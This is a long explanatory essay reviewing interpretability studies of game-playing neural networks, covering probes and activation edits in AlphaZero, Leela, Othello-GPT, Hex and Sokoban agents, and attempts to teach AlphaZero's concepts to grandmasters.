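Correlated concepts are a more serious problem for the chess result, and selectivity doesn't detect them. In most human games, a king behind a row of unmoved pawns is fairly safe, so a probe could predict king safety quite well from a network that tracked only those pawns. Testing the probe on new positions from the same database would not expose the mistake, because the correlation holds there too. The test would need positions where the correlation fails, such as a king with no pawns in front of it and no enemy pieces left to attack it.

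Imperfect scores are also hard to interpret. An r² of 0.75 means that the typical error is half as large as the ordinary spread of Stockfish's scores, and no threshold marks where a network starts to have a concept. A perfect score would not be ideal either, because it would mean that AlphaZero had reproduced the judgement of a weaker engine. In all 12 positions where the probe's total score for White was far above Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays them out separately, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account. At least some of the mismatch is therefore a sensible difference between the two programs.

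McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation and "not causation in any forms". To show that AlphaZero uses king safety, someone would have to change the relevant activations and see whether its play changed to match. They considered this but warned that such a change might put the network into a state that no real position produces, which would corrupt its later computation. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero-type agents in Hex, combined probes with tests of how the agents play.

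### Evidence from other chess networks

Outsiders can't repeat the study on AlphaZero because DeepMind has not released the network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated part of it on versions of Leela with nearly the same architecture. They probed 12 stages of training for eight concepts, including mate threats, doubled pawns and material advantage, and found a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results. The findings are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network. But Hammersborg and Strümke used the same kind of probe, so their results can't establish what the scores mean.

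*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applies related methods to a transformer that plays at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. Its premise is that if a model understands a concept, some direction in its activations should separate positions with the concept from those without it. This is a plausible requirement, but a model could meet it without understanding the concept. The transformer's trouble with Chess960 is a reason to be cautious about inferring understanding from such a direction.

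Litman removed parts of Maia-3 instead of probing it. Maia-3 is a network that imitates human players and takes a playing strength as an input. Raising that input from 700 to 2,500 Elo moved the parts that mattered most for a knight fork an average of 0.88 of a layer deeper in the eight-layer network, without changing any weights. A network can therefore compute the same concept at different depths depending on the test conditions. However, Maia-3 learned from human games, so this result can't show that human concepts arise without them.

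Sandmann and colleagues fed the activations from each layer of Leela's network directly into its policy head to see which move each layer favoured. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. A probe could still read later moves of the correct solution from the activations in these puzzles, so the network had computed the solution even though its final output favoured another move.

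## Does a model trained on Othello moves keep track of the board?

Othello-GPT is never shown the board, so it can work out the position only from the list of moves. Li and colleagues label the rows with letters and the columns with numbers. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, White starts with discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. Suppose the game opens C5, C6, D6. Black's disc on C5 traps the white disc on D5 against E5 and turns it black. White's disc on C6 traps the same disc along the diagonal to E4 and turns it white again. Black's disc on D6 then traps it against D4 and turns it black again. White can now play only C4 or E6, but if D5 were white, B5, D3, D7 and F5 would be legal too. The colour of the disc on D5 therefore affects which moves are legal, even though the list of moves never mentions D5.

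A model could memorise the answer for a game this short, but there are far too many longer games to memorise. To check whether the model relied on memorisation, Li and colleagues trained a version on 20 million random games that never opened with C5. Othello has only four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The new version's top choice was an illegal move 0.02% of the time on sequences outside its training data, compared with 0.01% for the ordinary version.

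### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares even in the best of the network's eight layers, not much better than the 26.7% they misclassified in a network with random weights. A small neural network used as a probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares in the version trained on random games and 9.4% in the version trained on championship games. When the network had random weights, this probe's error rate was about 25%.

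The second result is harder to interpret, because a neural network used as a probe may compute the board from the moves itself. The comparison with random weights shows that the probe can't do this from just any activations. But training might arrange the moves in a way that makes the board easy for the probe to compute, even if the Othello model doesn't use the board.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations and checked how the predicted moves changed. In the short game above, such an edit would change the probe's output for D5 to a white disc and leave its output for the other 63 squares the same. To find the edit, they kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board. They did this in the fourth layer and every layer after it, because later layers would otherwise pick up information from before the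 edit. If the network uses the board to choose moves, its predictions should now include B5, D3, D7 and F5.

They ran 1,000 edits that produced positions reachable in a legal game and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. If the altered board had six legal moves, for example, they took the network's top six predictions and counted the squares it wrongly included or left out. The average was 0.12 errors for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones. If the predictions had stayed as they were before the edit, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59. The unreachable positions are the better test, since the network can't have memorised the legal moves on a board that never occurs.

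### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The failure of the linear probes turned out to be a matter of labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The two ways of labelling come apart even in the three-move game:

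| Position | Next to move | D5 by colour | D5 by owner | D4 by colour | D4 by owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | White | Yours | Black | Mine |
| After C5 | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |
| After C6 | Black | White | Yours | Black | Mine |
| After D6 | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |

The disc on D5 changes colour with every move, but it always belongs to the opponent of whoever moves next. Ownership is more useful than colour for predicting legal moves, because a legal move traps "yours" between two of "mine" whichever colour is playing. The network can therefore use the same calculation for both players.

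If the network stores ownership, a linear probe can't recover colour from it. Let s be 1 for "yours" and −1 for "mine", and let t be 1 when White is to move and −1 when Black is. A disc is black when s and t are equal, so a linear probe for black discs would need a·s + b·t + c to be positive when both are 1 and when both are −1. Adding those two cases gives 2c > 0. The expression would also have to be negative when s and t differ, and adding those two cases gives 2c < 0, so no weights work. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time. In Nanda and colleagues' tests, linear probes for colour were right at most 75% of the time, while linear probes for ownership were right 99.6% of the time.

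A low probe score can therefore mean that the researchers probed for the wrong feature. This is another reason to be cautious about concluding that AlphaZero lacks the concepts that McGrath and colleagues could barely detect in it.

The new labels also made edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into one of the player's own by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to each layer's activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors. These results largely remove the doubt about the first probes, because a weighted sum is too simple to work out a whole game's flips by itself.

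A world model should also represent how moves change the board. Nanda and colleagues found a direction that marks the discs the latest move has just flipped. Subtracting it for one of those discs shifted the predicted moves, although less cleanly, towards those for a board where the disc had not flipped. The edit reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49 on average.

The network doesn't seem to rely only on its representation of the board. If it did, the whole board should be readable in an earlier layer than the correct legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the 30th move, the legal moves were readable before the whole board in more and more positions. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder method may be enough. But editing the board representation in these late positions still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without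 the edits. The network probably uses both the board representation and some shortcuts.

### Do other models do the same?

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of the model. Even a one-layer version made legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read who owned each disc about as well in that version as in the first layer of the full-size, eight-layer network, where it classified about 91% of squares correctly. Editing this internal board representation had little effect on the one-layer model's predictions, but in a four-layer model, edits changed the predictions much as they did in the full-size network.

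Hazineh and colleagues also edited the eight-layer network one layer at a time. Edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though the probes were most accurate in those two. In both cases, the network contained a readable board that it used little or not at all.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven families of language model, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the same two sets of games. After training on all the random games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary language didn't help and often made the models worse. When a model had to produce two moves in a row, its error rate rose to about 3–6%.

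Yuan and Søgaard consider their results stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. They aligned the final-layer activations of pairs of models and found similarities of up to 97.2%. I find this less persuasive than the edits, because two models can evidently have very similar activations while both track the board badly. The models they aligned had learned from only 20,000 games, and in the best-matched pair, Bart and Mistral trained on random games, each model's top move was illegal about a third of the time. Two models that relied on the same shortcuts would also have similar activations.

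Researchers have looked for the same thing in other games. Yuan and Søgaard cite work on checkers and mazes, as well as Adam Karvonen's 2024 paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*.

### A bag of heuristics

None of this explains how the network computes the state of the board. Othello-GPT can't replay the game move by move, flipping discs along the way as a person would, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

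Researchers who examined the network's internals in 2024 concluded that it uses many separate rules of thumb, or a "bag of heuristics". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rules. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is often right, because a disc on A4 must have trapped something and may well have trapped the discs below it. The rule can be wrong when the disc trapped others along the edge or a diagonal instead, and other rules then have to outweigh it.

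Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For every neuron (a single unit in a layer), they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well, with an r² above 0.7. The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy when trees replaced the well-predicted neurons, but its accuracy dropped sharply when those neurons were removed.

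They also switched off only the neurons whose trees respond to one pattern, such as a certain diagonal that makes H3 legal. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average where that kind of pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 where a different pattern did. The neurons are partly specialised, but other parts of the network partly do the same job. More than half of that layer's neurons fit no short rule, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the network also has mechanisms for flipping discs that their method doesn't cover.

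Some people take the bag of heuristics as evidence against a world model. Othello has one rule for trapping discs, which applies everywhere on the board and in all eight directions. A player who understands the rule doesn't relearn it for each corner, but Othello-GPT appears to have learned many local versions of it. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, it would have state-of-the-world understanding without principled understanding.

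The edits still show that the heuristics together produce a representation of the board that the network uses. Because the network has so few layers, it has to do most of its checks at the same time, and even an exact method run that way might look like a collection of local checks. It matters more whether the heuristics combine correctly for any sequence of moves, including unusual ones.

### Same board, different moves

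Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a low rate of illegal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

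Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that look further ahead. The compression test uses pairs of move lists that lead to the same board, such as C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5. Whatever is legal after one list is therefore legal after the other. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first list, then checked the same continuations after the second. The model failed on that pair if it gave any move in them a probability of 1% or less.

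The distinction test uses lists of moves that lead to different boards. For example, White can play E6 but not D3 after C5, C6, D6, and D3 but not E6 after C5, C6, E3. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions between two boards that match real differences, and recall is the share of the real differences that the model distinguishes.

Finally, they let the models play out games but sometimes replaced the chosen move with a random legal one (a "detour"), and counted how many games stayed legal to the end. They ran all these tests on Li and colleagues' original models.

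| Training games | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Legal games, no detours | Legal games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | not reported | not reported |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The model trained on random games passes almost perfectly, which is good evidence against the idea that its heuristics only work in familiar lines of play. The championship model plays flawless games when left to itself but goes wrong soon after someone else makes a move for it. This is striking because it had looked fairly competent in earlier tests, where about 95% of its top moves were legal and about 90% of squares were readable.

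The test is somewhat unfair to the championship model because the boards came from random games, which look nothing like expert play. The 1% threshold also counts against a model that has learned to avoid bad legal moves. But the model did badly on the detour test too, which has no such threshold.

Vafa and colleagues point out that models trained on random data recover more of the underlying structure, and they found the same with models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Random games cover more kinds of position, but there were also nearly 180 times as many of them in training, and the number of games makes a large difference. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, a GPT-2 model trained on 200,000 random games still chose an illegal move 13.6% of the time, while one trained on the smaller championship set did so 5.6% of the time, each tested on the kind of games it was trained on. We therefore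 can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from expert play itself.

### Using the board for something new

Someone who knows the position in an Othello game can use it for other purposes, such as counting the discs on the edge. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model further on a small number of labelled games. Then they looked at the labels it produced for other games and repeated the process with new random labels.

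A board the model hasn't seen has no correct label, but two games that reach the same board should always get the same label, and two games that reach different boards should agree only by chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training barely changed the first score and lowered the second. After Othello training, four other types of network improved on the first measure but also got worse on the second.

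Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to lump together boards with the same legal moves. When they trained one model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They conclude that the models recover "enough of" the board for their original task.

This result need not conflict with the near-perfect scores on the earlier tests, because they measure something different. The earlier tests stay within the task the model was trained for, where differences in the board eventually matter. The later test checks whether the model relies on the board when it learns something else. A model could do well on the earlier tests and still fail the later one, in which case its knowledge of the board would be real but limited to its original task.

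I would also be careful with the second score. A person who saw only a few labelled boards might reasonably give similar boards the same label, and would score lower for it. Boards with the same legal moves are probably alike in other ways, which could explain some of the grouping. The models tested were also newly trained, not Li and colleagues' original. Vafa and colleagues give the new models' rate of legal moves as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another, so these models may have learned the rules less well than the original.

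### Legal moves and good moves

There is strong evidence that the model trained on random games tracks the position and the rules. It almost always chooses legal moves, its activations encode the board, and editing that encoded board changes its predictions to match. This is not evidence about winning, since random games contain no strategy to copy.

Li and colleagues used their edits to map which discs affect a predicted move. In the model trained on random games, the important discs were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that it chooses moves for strategic reasons. But the same pattern would appear if those discs only helped the model predict what experts usually play. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to test whether the model's moves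 are good, whereas the studies described here score moves on whether they are legal.

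## Does the agent use the concepts found inside it?

McGrath and colleagues could read many chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, but they could not say whether AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves. To find out, researchers can set up positions that an agent wins only if it uses a certain concept, or, as they did with Othello-GPT, they can change the activations and see whether the agent's moves change too.

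### Forced tests in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues set up such positions and used them with probes to study AlphaZero-type agents that play Hex on a 9 by 9 board. The main agent won about 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to this size. Black moves first and can always win with perfect play, so the agent is strong but still loses some games it should win.

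The researchers chose nine concepts from strategy guides for Hex players:

| Concept | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Bridge | Two cells of one colour with two empty cells between them, either of which would link them |
| Crescent, trapezoid, span | Three larger patterns that guarantee a link in the middle of the board |
| Edge template | A pattern that guarantees a link from one cell to an edge |
| Ladder bottleneck | A position in which the defender can keep blocking an attack and win |
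| Ladder escape | A position in which the attacker already has a cell in the path of the attack and breaks through |
| Dead cell | An empty cell that can't affect the result, whichever player fills it |
| Captured cell | An empty cell that one player effectively owns, because that player can answer an intrusion by making it dead |

A bridge works because White can fill only one of the two empty cells at a time, and Black can then fill the other to complete the connection.

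The researchers built a forced test for the bridge by putting the pattern at a random place on an empty board and joining its two ends to Black's edges, so that the bridge was the only gap in Black's chain. They ran White's cells from White's edges up to the same gap and added a few random pieces to make the position valid. White then fills one of the bridge's two empty cells. Black must fill the other to win, because any other move lets White break through and win.

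For each concept, they made 100 test positions and another 2,500 boards for the probes. They ran the position tests and the probes at 21 stages of training, and compared the probes' results with those from a control task that used scrambled boards.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven positive concepts (every one in the table except dead and captured cells) to win. It began to improve on the forced tests about halfway through training, and search passed them earlier than the policy head did. The agent's play also began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that search discovers a concept by looking ahead, and that the network then acquires it as the policy head learns to match the search. If so, a probe can underestimate an agent, because for part of its training the agent used bridges that the probes could barely detect in its network.

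The probes read the same pattern most easily in the network's last layers when it was joined to the edges, so that using it would win the game, and in the middle layers when it stood alone on the board. One of the researchers' conjectures is that the last layers hold what matters for the next move because they are closest to the choice of that move.

As the researchers acknowledge, the agent might pass the forced tests without having seven separate concepts, because every test requires it to interrupt a chain that is about to win. For the bridge, a search that looks two moves ahead can find White's winning reply whether or not the agent has a concept of a bridge. The policy head doesn't search, so the tests it passes are better evidence.

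The researchers also did not test for a causal link. They didn't check whether the agent misplays a bridge on the boards where its network fails to represent one, so the probes and the forced tests could be measuring different things.

### Moves that make no difference

Dead and captured cells need a different test, because the agent should leave them alone. The researchers let the agent play both sides from positions that contained such cells and checked whether it filled them. At the end of training, it still did so in about 25% of the tests. The probes were also less successful with these two concepts than with most others.

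Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent will waste a move if doing so doesn't change the result. AlphaZero's training loss treats a win in 80 moves the same as a win in 40. In one position that Black was certain to win, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. Its value estimates for nearly all the available moves were above 0.98, so the search had little to distinguish the quickest win from slower ones. Commentators on AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol similarly called one of its late moves "slack".

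This explanation is plausible, but the test can't distinguish an agent that ignores dead cells from one that can't recognise them. A position in which one wasted move loses the game would distinguish them. The researchers used forced positions to test the positive concepts for much the same reason, after finding that the agent passed fewer tests when it had time to win slowly.

### Three tests for look-ahead in Leela

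Experiments that change a network's activations provide more direct evidence. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses several to test whether Leela's policy network, run without search, considers its later moves before choosing the next one. Looking ahead is a procedure rather than a concept like king safety, but the same doubt applies, because information about future moves could be present in the network and have no effect.

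In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

The researchers started from 900,000 puzzles on Lichess. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since these might not require look-ahead, and those that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 remained.

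Their first test was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the probability of the correct move dropped, that square held information the network needed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker version, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly miss the difference.

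In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. (If a move has probability p, its log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) That would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from the other 61 squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, which are bound to matter. These maximums averaged only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

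McGrath and colleagues had worried that editing activations could put a network into a state that no real position produces. Patching reduces this risk because the replacement activations come from a real board, but some risk remains because the network ends up with a mixture of activations from two boards.

The second test concerned attention, which Leela uses to pass information between squares. Each of its attention heads has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that control how much information flows from one square to another. One head in layer 12 often passed information from the third move's destination to the first move's. The researchers set the weight controlling that flow to zero and left the network's other attention weights, about 1.5 million of them, unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%.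 Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect.

Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the "rook heads" from passing on information from the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for knights and bishops. They used only puzzles that continued beyond the third move, and the blocking reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

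The third test used a probe trained to predict the third move's destination from the network's activations and the first move's destination. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The other two tests show that the network uses this information, which the probe alone can't show.

### Planning or patterns?

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their puzzles are unusually hard, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The experiments also covered only one line of play per puzzle, whereas a full search would compare several.

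*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, by Diogo Cruz, extended the tests to longer and branching lines. The fifth move's destination also affected the first move in most types of puzzle, and there were faint signs that the seventh move's destination did too. For branching lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Disturbing the square where one line's third move would land often made Leela more likely to start the other line, as one would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other.

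Even so, the network may be recognising patterns without working through the moves. It might have learned that a rook on h4 would endanger a king in a certain position, and stored that information on h4. Patching h4 would then disrupt its choice of move, even if it had never computed the knight sacrifice and the capture in order. One of Cruz's results is evidence against the network relying on a large stock of separate patterns, because the head in layer 12 seems to connect the third, fourth and fifth moves in the same way as the first three. But Cruz concludes that the experiments can't establish whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

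The evidence for planning is somewhat clearer in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to read an agent's planned route and then edited the plan. Edits in the agent's last layer made it walk a longer route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along a longer route in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a more precise edit that also works on hard levels, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how such a network builds its plans.

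### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

A network that looks ahead may not play the move that its look-ahead supports. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer of Leela's network favours a winning move but the network then drops it. They kept only puzzles in which the network finds the rest of the solution once the first move has been played for it.

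They repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on these puzzles and got similar results with somewhat smaller effects. The probe identified the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved.

The researchers also tested whether look-ahead produced the intermediate solution, since finding look-ahead in a puzzle does not prove that it did. They used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the right move first. Removing the single attention weight in layer 12 changed that layer's top move in 29.9% of them, while removing the head's other 4,095 weights did so in 9.8%. Also removing a similar weight in layer 13 raised the share from 29.9% to 44.4%. Look-ahead therefore seems necessary in a large share of these puzzles. In the rest, the information may have taken another route, or the move may have come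 from a rule of thumb.

About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. To measure this tendency, the researchers calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would raise or lower Stockfish's scores for king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

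The researchers then changed the activations in the second-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. After this change, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the direction and strength of the change using a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. On that set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before, but failed 129 it had solved. Random changes helped much less.

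This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures. But the 71.7% doesn't measure how often that preference overrode a solution the network had already found. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a network that plays more boldly will solve more of them, including some it had not worked out.

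The result also does not show that Leela has a concept of threats like Stockfish's. The researchers found the steering direction by calculating which change in activations would most affect the chosen moves' threat scores, not by looking for a representation of threats inside the network.

The last layer's caution usually improves the network's play. In a tournament between policies from different layers, the full network was rated 2,268 and the second-to-last layer 1,670. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the network would have learned to play these moves if such positions had come up in training. They probably never did, and the network applied a habit that works well in ordinary games.

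### What search does to these errors

In the forgotten puzzles, the value head, like the policy head, tends to miss the win in the puzzle position. It gives the player only a 21.6% chance of winning there on average, compared with 75.6% after the right move. Once the moves have been played, it does seem to rank them more accurately than the policy head. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network prefers.

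Search can exploit this difference because it applies the value head to the later positions. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine on the forgotten puzzles with different numbers of visits. They also tested a version that took its policy from the second-to-last layer. The table shows how often each version played the right first move.

| Visits | Normal policy | Policy from the second-to-last layer |
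|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With one visit, the engine plays the policy's first choice, which is by definition wrong in every forgotten puzzle. Eight visits correct more than half of these errors, and 2,048 correct nearly all of them. The last layer's bias toward cautious moves delays the solution but rarely prevents the engine from finding it.

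### Knowing a concept and acting on it

A chess player may notice a winning sacrifice, distrust it and play a safe move instead. Leela's network resembles her in some ways, since it computes information that favours the sacrifice and then selects another move. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks a concept. Predicting an agent's moves from a mechanism found inside it is equally risky, because another mechanism may override the first.

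The comparison with the player is imperfect because she can return to the sacrifice and check whether her distrust was justified, while the network produces its answer in a single pass. The full engine can check by searching, so whether "Leela" acts on what it has computed depends on whether the name refers to the network alone or to the network with search. In Hex, too, the agent used concepts through search before its network had fully learned them. The whole system is the right thing to test for a claim about how the superhuman agent behaves.

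Search doesn't always recover the winning move, though. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, the training search failed to settle on the move that an intermediate layer had favoured, although Stockfish confirms that this move wins. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the move as lost, so the search gave it few visits.

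## Can the agent's knowledge be taught or explained to people?

When a person teaches others something they didn't know, we usually take it as evidence that she understands it. People have also learned from AlphaZero-type agents, although these produce moves and evaluations but no reasons. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, on joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners of a Go board. During 40 days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero found the joseki that people already played, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Silver says that professionals now study the new sequences and use them in top competitions. The players had to work out for themselves why the new sequences were good.

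### Searching for concepts that people lack

McGrath and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for human chess concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters. *PNAS* published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

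A probe needs labelled examples, which nobody can supply for an unknown concept. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search instead. In any position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. If a concept motivates the chosen line, it should be more strongly present in the activations along that line than along a rejected one. The researchers therefore looked for a list of weights v, which they call a concept vector, such that

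v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the list of activations after a certain number of moves on the chosen line and z⁻ the list after the same number on the rejected line. Of all the vectors that satisfy these comparisons, they took the one whose weights have the smallest total size. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branch off later, to rule out accidental differences.

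Suppose a layer has only three activations. After one move they are 5, 2 and 4 on the chosen line and 3, 2 and 3 on the rejected one. After two moves they are 4, 1 and 6 on the chosen line and 2, 2 and 6 on the rejected one. Only the first activation is higher on the chosen line after both moves. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so suppose we also require a gap of at least 1. The smallest vector is then (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 at both steps.

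Because the vector has 16,384 weights, some choice of weights will nearly always fit the comparisons from a single position, whether or not they reflect a concept. A fit is therefore weak evidence of a concept unless the vector also passes a further test.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and require that one agent can teach it to another. To test a candidate concept, they collected "prototypes", which are other positions where the concept's vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the final version's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

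For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copies trained on prototypes did better than the others on new prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. But the copies trained on prototypes also did better than the others on new random positions, so some of the benefit may come from prototypes being instructive in general rather than from the particular concept.

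For the novelty filter, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, although AlphaZero's board positions were no more varied. A concept counted as novel if the main directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector more accurately than the same number from human games, however many directions were compared. The filter removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

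The novelty filter can wrongly count a concept as new when grandmasters know it but rarely play it, perhaps because it is risky or because their opponents avoid it.

### Teaching four world champions

Schut and colleagues then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They tried these unaided, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

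In one puzzle, the grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, whereas White would be lost without the pawn on h6.

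| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make a chance result very unlikely. But if the concepts are treated as independent, eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain is still well above zero by that measure. A cruder test that counts only rises and falls gives weaker evidence, since a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time if both were equally likely.

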